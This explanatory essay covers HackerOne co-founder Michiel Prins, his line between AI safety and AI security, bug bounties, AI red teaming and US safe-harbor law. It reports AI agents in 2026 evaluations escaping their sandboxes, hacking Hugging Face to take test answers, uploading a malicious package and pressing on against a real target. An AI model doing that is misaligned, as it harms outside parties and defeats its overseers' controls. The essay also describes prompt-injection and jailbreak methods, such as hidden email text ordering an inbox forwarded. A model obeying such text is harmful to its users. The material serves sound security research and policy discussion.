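# Michiel Prins on AI safety, AI security and paying hackers to test AI

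## Who Michiel Prins is and what he has said about AI

Michiel Prins is a Dutch security researcher and a co-founder of HackerOne, a San Francisco company that pays outside hackers to find flaws in its customers' computer systems. He distinguishes AI security, which protects an AI system from the outside world, from AI safety, which protects the outside world from the AI system. He wants companies to pay outsiders to test for both. He expects AI tools that search for software flaws to work alongside human hackers, not replace them.

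### Career and company

Prins has a computer science degree from Hanze University Groningen, in the Netherlands, where he studied from 2007 to 2011. According to The Org's *Michiel Prins*, his early work included research on vulnerability scanners at the security firm Fox-IT and a penetration-testing company, Online 24, that he co-founded. In a penetration test, a client hires a small team for an agreed period to break into its systems and explain how they did it. Online 24's clients included Twitter, Facebook, Evernote and Airbnb, according to the biography in SC Media's *AI Red Teaming Comes to Bug Bounties*. SANS, a security training organisation, publishes almost the same biography, so both probably came from Prins or HackerOne.

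Perlroth's June 2015 New York Times article, *HackerOne connects hackers with companies, and hopes for a win-win*, gives an independent account of HackerOne's founding. In 2011, Prins and Jobert Abma, another Dutch hacker in his early twenties, listed 100 technology companies and set out to hack them all. They called it the Hack 100, and they found flaws at every company on the list, including Google, Apple and Microsoft. About a third of the companies ignored their warnings, another third thanked them but fixed nothing, and the rest hurried to fix the flaws. The two were partly lucky that nobody called the police, since companies at the time often threatened people who reported flaws.

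Prins and Abma sent one warning to Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, who printed it and handed it to Alex Rice, the head of product security. Rice invited the pair to lunch, worked with them on the fix and paid them $4,000. A year later he joined the company they had started with Merijn Terheggen, a Dutch entrepreneur living in Silicon Valley.

Prins has worked on HackerOne's product since August 2012. The company's pages, including one from 2026, give his title as co-founder and senior director of product management. Security Boulevard's *HackerOne Adds AI Agent to Validate Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls him "head of product", but that seems to be loose wording, because SiliconANGLE (2025) names Nidhi Aggarwal as chief product officer. He helps shape what the company builds, but other people outrank him in deciding what it sells.

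In 2015 HackerOne charged customers a 20% commission on top of each bounty they paid, while its rival Bugcrowd charged a subscription (Fortune, 2015). By then, about 1,500 hackers had earned a little over $3 million in total through HackerOne. HackerOne says its programmes paid $81 million in bounties in 2025, 13% more than the year before. The company also sells HackerOne AI Red Teaming, in which chosen researchers attack a customer's AI system before release. In March 2026 it launched an automated product that tests AI systems for prompt injection, a particular kind of attack (HackerOne, 2026). In June it introduced a platform of AI agents that continuously look for flaws (Security Boulevard, *HackerOne Unveils Agentic AI Platform to Discover and Validate Vulnerabilities Faster*, 2026).

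Prins recommends what his employer sells. That doesn't make him wrong, since someone who believed in paid outside testing would naturally start a company to provide it. But most of the figures that support him come from HackerOne, and they are sometimes hard to reconcile. In October 2025 the company said that 1,121 customer programmes let hackers test AI systems, up 270% in a year, which implies about 300 the year before. In November 2026 its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years. Doubling from 300 would give only 600, so the two statements must be based on different counts or different starting dates. Both indicate growth, but neither is strong evidence of how much.

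### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. For example, a cinema chain that sells tickets online might run one.

The chain first publishes its rules. Hackers may test the website and the phone app, which are "in scope", but not the systems of the bank that handles its payments. They may look at only as much customer data as they need to show that a flaw exists. In return, the chain offers safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who tests in good faith and follows the rules. Prins and Abma had no such promise when they worked through their list of 100. Finally, the chain publishes a price list, say from $100 for a trivial flaw to $5,000 for a disastrous one.

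A researcher buys a ticket and notices that the web address of her confirmation page ends in 48213. She changes the last digit to 2, and a stranger's name, seat and email address appear. She stops there and writes a report with the steps she took, a screenshot, and a sentence explaining that a thief could count downwards and copy the details of every customer the chain has ever had.

The next step is triage, the sorting of incoming reports. Somebody checks that the hacker's steps work, confirms that the page is in scope, looks for an earlier report of the same flaw, and judges how much harm it could do. Many companies would rather not do this themselves, because many of the reports are wrong or trivial. In his 2025 post *Beyond the Noise*, Prins wrote that more than 85% of HackerOne programmes leave triage to HackerOne's own staff and software.

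The report turns out to be valid, the chain rates the flaw as serious, and the researcher gets $1,000. At the 2015 commission rate, HackerOne would collect another $200 from the chain. Developers then change the site so that it checks who is requesting a ticket before showing it, and the researcher tries the same trick again to make sure it no longer works. A second researcher who reported the same flaw a day later would usually earn nothing, as would someone who searched for a week and found nothing, whereas a penetration tester would be paid for that week regardless.

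An organisation can also publish rules for reporting flaws, called a vulnerability disclosure policy, without paying for reports. The process is then the same as in this story, but without the price list or the $1,000 payment.

The arrangement works because a stranger can prove that the flaw is real, which takes a minute with the ticket page. Proof is harder with an AI system. If a chatbot gives a cruel answer once in fifty tries, somebody has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a flaw and how many tries are needed to prove it.

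### Red teaming, guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming means attacking your own side to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the name to American military simulations of the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy team and blue for the home team. Security professionals borrowed the term for staged attacks on buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them to describe attempts to make an AI system fail.

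A guardrail is a measure meant to stop an AI system from producing forbidden output. It may be part of the model's training or a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its guardrails, such as a request for a forbidden recipe presented as a scene in a play. A universal jailbreak uses the same trick to get past them for many forbidden questions.

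In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system reads. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email might open a message containing white text on a white background that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant may obey even though its user asked for nothing improper. A prompt injection works against the user or the system's owner, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from the user. The two categories overlap in practice. HackerOne's *8 AI Cybersecurity Concepts Every CISO Must Know* defines prompt injection as malicious input that manipulates a model's output, which would also describe most jailbreaks. The company's reported 540% rise in valid prompt-injection reports during 2025 may therefore cover more than hidden instructions.

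### What he has said, and who wrote it down

Prins has given his views on AI in blog posts, webinars, a podcast and a few press quotations. He wrote some of this material alone and some with colleagues, and much of the rest is HackerOne's summaries of his spoken remarks.

The record starts in late 2023 with *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, a post by Rice, Sherrets and Prins that explains how the company had adapted the bug bounty to test AI systems for safety. The post is undated, but it describes President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, as recent. Its named quotations come from Dane Sherrets, an architect of testing programmes at HackerOne, and another colleague, Josh Donlan. Prins therefore shares responsibility for the method, but there is no way to tell which parts of it are his.

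His next statement appeared in a press release at the end of February 2024, when HackerOne launched Hai, an AI assistant that helps customers understand the flaw reports they receive. SecurityBrief's *Michiel Prins stories* dates its own coverage of the launch to 29 February. In the release, as reprinted by Security Informed, Prins said AI products "can't be successful without human input". Communications staff often draft such quotations, and this one is short and general. According to the same release, more than 200 hackers had reported over 1,200 safety and security flaws in AI systems since January 2023, for a little more than $230,000 in bounties, or roughly $190 a flaw, which is not much money for skilled work.

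On 26 January 2025, Enterprise Security Weekly (2025), a podcast for corporate security staff, released an interview in which Prins introduced AI red teaming as a new service. The hosts, rather than Prins, wrote the published description, including its remark that the work is unlike anything bug hunters had tackled before.

Prins's clearest statements in his own name are two posts about hackbots, HackerOne's term for AI assistants and agents that look for vulnerabilities. *Welcome, Hackbots*, published in February 2025, allowed these tools on the platform under four rules. Around July, he reviewed how they had done in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*. He was also the sole author of *Beyond the Noise*, the post on triage, that year. Even in these posts he mostly writes "we", as an officer of the company announcing policy, so not every sentence is necessarily his personal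 view.

Prins's distinction between safety and security comes from a webinar with Leonard Tang, a co-founder of Haize Labs, which makes automated tools for testing AI. Security Buzz's *Is Your AI Deployment Risky?* (2025) lists the webinar for 25 June 2025, but that was a later showing, because HackerOne's written summary, *Is Your AI Deployment a Risk Waiting to Happen?*, is dated 4 April. The summary credits the definitions of security, safety and reliability to Prins and Tang together and gives them in HackerOne's wording. Its only two direct quotations from Prins, on testing continuously and on doing one's homework, don't contain the distinction. He plainly endorses it, but whether he or Tang came up with the phrasing is unknown.

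A second webinar brought Prins together with Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and two specialists from Amazon Web Services. The webinar has no firm date, but HackerOne's write-up, the list of eight concepts with the broad definition of prompt injection, links to an article from March 2025 and so was probably published later. It quotes Prins directly on the value of mixing "fresh eyes and expert eyes" in a testing team. The write-up needs some care because it wrongly describes Clinton as Anthropic's chief executive. The event page, HackerOne's *Deploy GenAI with Confidence*, correctly lists him as chief information security officer. The write-up also expands MCP, a well-known technical standard, as Model Control Protocol instead of Model Context Protocol.

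Later in 2025 HackerOne split its public leaderboard, which ranks researchers by their results, into one list for individuals and another for collectives, including AI-powered ones. Prins explained the change in HackerOne's interview *Hacking in the Age of AI*, where he speaks at greater length than anywhere else outside his own posts. His employer asked the questions, and several are ones a hesitant customer might ask a salesman, such as why anyone should still pay for a bounty programme once they can hire an AI hackbot.

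In February 2026, Security Boulevard reported Prins's remarks on a new AI agent that checks whether a reported flaw really exists in a customer's systems. The article only paraphrases him, so it is evidence of his general points but not his wording. In *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, a statement on the company's own use of AI, Singh and Prins (2026) wrote that its AI agents may carry out long tasks by themselves, but that by default a person must approve anything with real consequences, such as paying a bounty. Sandeep Singh is HackerOne's vice president for product strategy. The statement is a vendor's promise to its customers and the most recent text on AI that lists Prins as an author.

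Readers may mistake the views of three colleagues for Prins's, because they often speak on the same subjects. Sherrets writes about method in *AI Security 101*, an introduction to AI red teaming, and *Recap*, a report on a live question session with the hackers Katie Paxton-Fear and Joseph Thacker. Prins did not take part in that session. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, addresses the law, including whether safe harbor covers people who test AI. Sprague, chief executive since 2024, speaks for the business. In her interview with Zorz, which is more recent than anything from Prins, she says more bluntly than he did in his 2025 posts that she expects researchers to earn less from reporting routine flaws as automated tools get better at finding them.

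## How Prins separates AI safety from AI security, and what the line means in US law

In their 2025 webinar, Prins and Leonard Tang added a third kind of risk, AI reliability, to security (protecting the AI system from the world) and safety (protecting the world from the AI system). Reliability means making sure the system behaves as expected. According to HackerOne, Tang added that all three kinds of failure occur because AI models are so sensitive that slightly different inputs can produce wildly different outputs.

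If a thief tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing a customer's balance, that is a security failure. If the chatbot tells a customer in debt that he deserves his troubles, that is a safety failure. If it quotes last year's interest rate, it is unreliable.

### Where the definition comes from, and its rivals

Prins and Tang were repeating an older engineering distinction, with reliability added. At a 2012 London conference on transport systems, Tony Bull of Notitia Salu described security as protecting the system from the environment, and safety as protecting the environment from the system, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Safety & Security* (2012). About a year before the webinar, Qi, Huang and colleagues applied almost the same formula to AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024). They note that nuclear treaties had long treated accidents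 and sabotage as separate subjects.

In HackerOne's customer guide, *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, safety testing aims to stop a model from producing harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions or offensive language. Security testing aims to stop attackers from using the AI to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the systems around it, for example by reading secret data, altering it or knocking a service offline. This definition of safety is narrower than Prins's. It omits much of the harm to the outside world that his sentence includes, such as an AI agent deleting a stranger's files.

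Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, credits Prins with the distinction but applies it in her own way. In *AI Security vs. AI Safety*, she counts both bias and "revealing sensitive information" as safety risks, though most security staff would consider the second a security matter. CSET defines safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, and security as defending systems against malicious actors. These definitions also overlap, since people who misuse a chatbot are often malicious.

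Lin (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a lecture at Ohio State University, draws the line by intent instead, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate harm to security. Lin calls it a safety issue when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because of bias in its training data, but a security issue when someone uses a jailbreak to get the same advice. Under Prins's definition, both are safety problems because the danger is to people outside the system. The two approaches agree on most easy cases but differ on misuse, when someone deliberately uses an AI system to harm other people.

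### Why keep them apart at all

The best argument for the distinction is practical. A security flaw usually harms the system's owner or the customers whose data it holds, and a stranger can prove that it exists, as with the cinema's ticket page. Whether an answer is harmful, however, depends on a policy that somebody has to write beforehand. In *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024), HackerOne warned the US government against telling testers simply to generate an image of some harmful subject, because they will then send in pictures that meet the letter of the request but not its intention.

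Safety and security testing also need different people. In the live question session that Sherrets wrote up, the hacker Joseph Thacker warned that bounty hunters and even penetration testers "are not going to think through a safety lens by default". Lin would fix a model that goes wrong unprompted through better training and alignment, but would protect a model under attack by checking and filtering its inputs. Engineers who can do one of these jobs may know little about the other.

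Qi and colleagues add an argument from probability. Accidents follow patterns, so a company with enough data can estimate how often they will happen. It can't estimate attacks the same way, because a failure that ordinary use triggers once in a million times can happen every time once an attacker knows what triggers it. A low accident rate is therefore almost no evidence that a system will withstand attacks, and security teams have to plan for the worst case. For the same reason, a guardrail may spare ordinary users a lot of harmful material and still fail to stop a determined attacker.

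That is a good reason to separate accidents from attacks, but it supports Lin's distinction better than Prins's. Someone who uses Prins's definitions still has to ask, for each safety risk, whether to expect an accident or an attack, because the two require different tests.

### The definitions on real cases

In September 2023 Google connected its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, to its users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Two hackers, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, soon found a way to make Bard send the contents of an email to a server they controlled. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) reports that Google paid them a $20,000 bounty for it. Thacker and two others had independently found a similar flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, they reported it on 19 September and Google confirmed a fix a month later. HackerOne's guide treats the two discoveries as one,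 but it rightly classes the leak as a security problem, because an attacker could use it to read private data.

Bard also revealed sensitive information, which Sprague lists under safety. But her definition of security includes confidentiality, so the leak fits both categories. Her view holds up when no attacker is involved. For example, a chatbot could recite one customer's address to another, and the system itself would then have harmed an outsider. "Revealing sensitive information" therefore doesn't belong in either category until somebody has found the cause.

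The Air Canada case, which HackerOne cites in its summary of the webinar, involved no attacker. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later said this was not allowed. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in Moffatt's favour in the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

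HackerOne calls the chatbot's mistake a hallucination, meaning that an AI model made something up. That is a guess because, as the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution*, the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

If it did, the failure fits best under reliability, because the chatbot didn't do what its owner expected. It also cost a member of the public money, so on a literal reading of Prins's definition it was a safety failure too. Lin, who has no separate category for reliability, puts hallucinations under safety. Prins's categories overlap because he defines reliability by how the system behaves and safety by who gets hurt, so one wrong answer can be a failure of both.

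Jailbreaking a model to get weapons instructions is also both a safety problem and a security problem. It is a safety problem because the instructions endanger other people, and HackerOne's guide treats it as one. But the user has also defeated a protection the developer built. In another HackerOne post, *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, Singh describes jailbreaking as a direct form of prompt injection, and so as a security vulnerability.

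Classing a jailbreak as a safety or a security problem affects how seriously a company takes the report. Critics of jailbreak research often object that the bomb recipes it produces are naive and impractical. On a strict safety view, a useless recipe is a minor finding. Qi and colleagues reply that the broken guardrail is a security failure however poor the recipe, and that developers should learn to defend guardrails before models can provide more dangerous information. That seems right, and it means a company's safety and security teams both need to look at the report.

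### AI agents that got out

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed failures that are much harder to classify. OpenAI (2026) had been testing several models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages, and exploited the flaw to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems and took the answers from its database.

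OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models didn't have to break out, because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Another continued after recognising that its target was real, while a third, the most recent, stopped when it realised this.

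Prins's definitions fit this incident rather well. It was a security breach for Hugging Face, because something from outside broke in, and a safety failure for OpenAI, because its own system harmed somebody outside. The definitions also point to different repairs, since Hugging Face had to secure its servers, while OpenAI had to improve both its models' behaviour and the environment meant to contain them. Lin's question about intent is harder to answer, because no person meant to attack Hugging Face, yet the models did so quite deliberately.

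Reliability is less helpful here, because the models that hacked had been told to. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give a model the right aims. The open connection supports that view, but the model that kept going after it recognised a real target is evidence against it. Anthropic concedes that the model behind the booby-trapped package fell short of ideal behaviour.

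It is unclear whether Prins meant "protecting the outside world" to include loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. His words are broad enough to include it, and Qi and colleagues, who use almost the same wording, explicitly list "uncontrolled rogue AIs" among safety concerns. But the only example in the webinar summary is toxic outputs, and HackerOne's guide is entirely about harmful content. Loss of control would also be hard to catch with the testing he recommends. Outside hackers usually attack a product that a company has opened to them, whereas these agents escaped during specialised tests, and one of OpenAI's models was a research prototype that the company never planned to release.

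Congress has run into a similar difficulty. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But according to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report incidents only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a structured test, so OpenAI would apparently not have had to report it. The bill was drafted before the breach was disclosed, which probably explains the gap.

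### Why the label matters in US law

In the United States, whether the law protects a researcher can depend on whether her work counts as safety or security. The two federal laws that matter most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans people from bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

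In 2015 the government exempted good-faith security research from Section 1201, and in 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute such research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The 2022 policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing.

The usual definition of good-faith security research, which HackerOne also uses, covers testing done solely to find, investigate or fix a security flaw. It doesn't cover a researcher who sends a thousand invented CVs to a hiring model to see whether it marks down women, because she isn't looking for a security flaw. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage this kind of work by implicitly threatening to ban those who do it.

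HackerOne has campaigned to close the gap since at least 2024. The campaign is the work of Ilona Cohen, who signed the filings and wrote the commentary on them. Prins's name is on none of them, although the first filing cites the red-teaming playbook he co-wrote.

That first filing responded to a request under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI. In February 2024 HackerOne advised NIST that organisations should accept reports of non-security flaws through a separate process, often with different staff, because judging them takes different skills. It also wanted existing legal protections to cover people who report such flaws. Cohen treated bias as a harm "unrelated to security and safety", whereas Sprague later put it under safety. This disagreement within HackerOne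 is good evidence that the law shouldn't depend on how bias is classified.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The next month, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that the American and British governments were recasting AI safety as mainly a security issue. Experts warned that a narrow definition could leave out ethical concerns such as bias.

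### The copyright petition

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from Section 1201. A group of AI researchers asked for one that would cover testing for bias, harmful outputs and similar faults. HackerOne and the Justice Department supported the request. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, rejected it on 28 October 2024.

In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen gives two grounds for the refusal. The researchers had not shown that Section 1201 significantly deterred their work. Most of their methods also needed no exemption because they didn't break a digital lock. Those methods include jailbreak prompts, prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user may send requests.

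The refusal was therefore only a partial defeat, because someone who tests a chatbot just by typing into it now has a good answer to a legal threat under Section 1201. But Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warn that a researcher who breaks encryption to study a model for bias probably still violates the section, while one who does it to look for security flaws may be exempt. The ruling also did not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

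### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and HackerOne's safe harbor

Cohen wrote to the Justice Department in April 2024, asking it to extend its 2022 policy to AI research on non-security harms. The department had not done so by October 2025, when she took the request to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she argued that people who test for toxic content or unintended outcomes could still be prosecuted, and asked the office to lead a government-wide effort to protect them.

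In January 2026 HackerOne offered a private substitute, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive some restrictive terms of service. It also promises to support researchers if someone else pursues them over authorised work (HackerOne (2026)). The promise covers attempts to bypass safety measures and provoke unintended outputs, whether or not they expose a security flaw. An owner's written permission gives researchers substantial protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because liability under the Act depends on authorisation.

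The safe harbor covers only the owner's own systems, though. Suppose the cinema chain adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The chain can promise not to sue, but it can't make that promise for the model's developer or bind a federal prosecutor. Companies also have to opt in to this safe harbor, whereas HackerOne enables its older one for security research by default in new programmes. Even after a company opts in, researchers may test only what the programme's rules put in scope.

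The leading AI developers have their own rules. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI selects and commissions its outside red-teamers. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Cohen wants the government to move beyond this same security-only wording.

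A 2026 executive order made the question more pressing by directing the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who illegally use AI to access or damage computers. Cohen, in *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order*, wrote that much would depend on whether the enforcement guidance included clear safe harbors for legitimate research. As she summarises it, the rest of the order concerns software vulnerabilities and models with advanced hacking abilities, and she mentions nothing in it that would help the researcher with the thousand CVs.

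## The case for paying outside hackers to test AI

Prins wants companies to pay outsiders to attack their AI systems for as long as those systems keep changing.

### The argument step by step

Prins starts from the threat model, a written account of who might cause harm through a system, how, and what is at stake. Each deployment needs its own threat model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI red team, gives the example of a model that might help one person write stories and summarise another's medical records, and the second use is far riskier. Even if a developer tests its model thoroughly, its customers still have to test what they build on it.

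AI systems also keep changing. According to HackerOne, Prins said in the 2025 webinar with Leonard Tang that "a new model, a new system prompt, a new tool integration" each bring new risk. (A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot.) A clean test result may be out of date within months, so he wants testing to be continuous.

The argument so far supports frequent testing by anybody. Microsoft's red team works in-house, and Bullwinkel and colleagues also concluded that the job never ends. To make the case for outsiders, Prins must show that in-house teams miss things that other people notice. HackerOne's summary of the webinar claims only that such teams can't always keep up. His colleagues Cohen and Sherrets go further in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, reporting the view of several workshop participants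 that people close to a system often overlook its flaws.

In remarks quoted by HackerOne, Prins recalled seeing someone who had never studied AI, and was probably probing an AI system for the first time, get past protections built by "very smart people". He therefore prefers to mix "fresh eyes and expert eyes". Ilana Arbisser, the technical lead for AI safety at Snap, which owns Snapchat, was surprised that many of the researchers who got around Snap's filters knew little about AI.

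Another, more ordinary explanation fits both observations. Arbisser also remarked that some people are much better at this than others. If the talent is rare and a company can't tell beforehand who has it, it makes sense to let many people try, and in a new field most of them will be newcomers. The company would still have a reason to use outsiders, but the reason would be their number rather than their fresh perspective. Neither Prins nor Snap has published a comparison of newcomers and experts on the same task.

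### How the playbook alters an ordinary bounty

In their playbook, Rice and colleagues (Prins among them) kept the bounty's rewards for results and changed most of the rest.

The playbook recommends a team of 15 to 25 testers from varied backgrounds, who collaborate for 15 to 60 days. Each tester gets a fixed fee, plus rewards for achieving specific outcomes. The playbook cites only experience as the reason for the fee, but without it, a hacker who found nothing on a robust chatbot would probably pick an easier target next time. The fee should also make testers more willing to share a promising trick instead of rushing to report it first.

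The customer has to brief the team on what the system is for, what safeguards it has and what counts as a failure. Someone testing an image generator for teenagers, for instance, needs to know how much violence the company allows in images.

Most of these engagements are private because the findings are sensitive. Rice and colleagues cite one successful exception, which predates the playbook. In 2021 Twitter and HackerOne ran a public bias bounty at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and invited people to look for bias in the site's image-cropping algorithm. The entrants' work confirmed several biases.

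Testers may spend weeks provoking a model into producing disturbing material. The playbook therefore limits the work to adults who have explicitly consented, and calls for mental health support and breaks. Before the Snap exercises, organisers asked candidates how much offensive content they could tolerate. HackerOne's platform blurred each harmful image until the viewer asked to see it.

The time limit doesn't fit well with Prins's later call for continuous testing. Rice and colleagues mention a handful of engagements with no end date, but a customer who buys 60 days of testing and changes its model in the third month again has a largely untested model.

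### Deciding whether a finding is real

In HackerOne's account of the Snap exercises, Sherrets says triage staff can't rely on repeating a tester's steps with generative AI, because the model gives a different answer each time.

If a chatbot gives a cruel answer once in fifty tries, someone who checks the report by entering the same prompt ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it. Raising that to 95% takes about 150 tries, and someone then has to read all 150 answers.

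OpenAI (2026) handles the problem with a threshold. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. This makes them quick to check, since five tries will expose such an attack 97% of the time. But the rule also excludes attacks that would still be useful to criminals. For example, if 10,000 agents read a web page with hidden text that works one time in fifty, it would hijack about 200 of them.

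Even an answer that a model gives every time may not be a flaw, because people disagree about what is harmful. When a researcher presented apparent jailbreaks of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic replied that some outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product.

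A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle. Anthropic has drafted one, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, and how easily attackers could discover and use it. A jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would score zero today because every scanner can find it. In December 2021, when no other tool could, it would have been serious. The scale doesn't cover cruel chatbots or shocking pictures, where opinions differ most.

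### What the paid tests found

In one engagement that Rice and colleagues describe, 18 testers made 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks. That leaves at least 75 for the other 13 days, or about six a day. The testers probably found the easy flaws first, but a one-day test would have missed about three quarters of the total. Rice and colleagues don't name the customer, or say how serious the flaws were or how many the customer's own staff already knew about. The testers were clearly productive, but it's unclear whether insiders would have done worse.

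Snap set its testers more precise targets. Before launching its first text-to-image product, it described over 100 pictures that would break its rules, across eight categories such as violence and eating disorders, and offered a bounty for each. When several people produced the same picture, Snap paid the bounty for the most realistic version and gave bonuses for other useful submissions. It removed each target once someone had produced it, so that testers would move on.

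A second exercise had only ten targets, which paid more, and just four of the 21 researchers produced any of them. Snap had chosen these targets because they were hard, so the low success rate isn't evidence that its filters had improved. A fixed fee matters in such cases because, without one, the other 17 researchers would have earned nothing even though they had done what Snap wanted.

Anthropic has published stronger evidence, including the test design, the hours spent and a defeat of its defences. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two human tests of its classifiers, the AI filters it uses as guardrails. In the first, a bounty programme that HackerOne supported, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They were offered up to $15,000 to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and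 nuclear weapons with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run.

The second test was a public demo of a later version, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried and failed. The system held for five days, and then four entrants passed all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

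Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning a poisoning would have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also did not repair the classifiers during the week as attacks came in.

The four winning entries earned a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing by all participants. That is very cheap for skilled work, because nearly everyone worked for nothing. Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until the third day. Paying everyone $50 an hour would have cost $185,000. The playbook's fixed fee is fairer to testers, but a company that adopts it loses much of this saving.

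### What a bounty can't measure

A successful jailbreak proves that a flaw exists, but measuring how often ordinary users will encounter problems takes repeated tests. To check an image generator for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote descriptions of everyday scenes that didn't specify anyone's gender, submitted each one 50 times, and counted the men and women in the results. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against Claude and found that its later classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

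But, as Qi and colleagues argued about accidents and attacks, a low average failure rate offers little assurance against a determined attacker. Anthropic could not have predicted from the 4.4% figure that somebody would clear all eight levels within a week. A company needs both kinds of test to learn how often its system fails and how badly it can fail.

Bounties that find nothing are harder to defend. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been as easy to break, 3,000 hours of testing would still have found none about 44% of the time, assuming that successes arrive at random and every hour of effort is equally effective. The fact that testers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype is therefore weak evidence that it was stronger than the demo.

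As a rule of thumb, if a search finds nothing in a given number of hours, one can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below three in that many hours. For the prototype, that means less than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. SecurityWeek reported that an external bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak before the release of Fable 5. On its own, that result rules out only a rate above about one per 330 hours, and the crowd at the 2025 demo put in more than 330 hours on an average day. Other testers, including the American government and the UK AI Security Institute, also found none (Quartz (2026)), which makes the result more reassuring. However, a skilled attacker may achieve as much in one hour as anyone else would in a hundred.

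The best reply is to treat the hours of testing as the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that every system can be broken, so security should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of Anthropic's next generation of filters, takes this approach. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of human testing, but the study also compares systems by how often testers found lesser vulnerabilities and how quickly they found the first. These figures are more useful than a statement that the system withstood testing.

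### People and automated tools

Once someone has discovered an attack, a machine can repeat it thousands of times for very little money, so it makes no sense to pay 20 people to keep trying known attacks.

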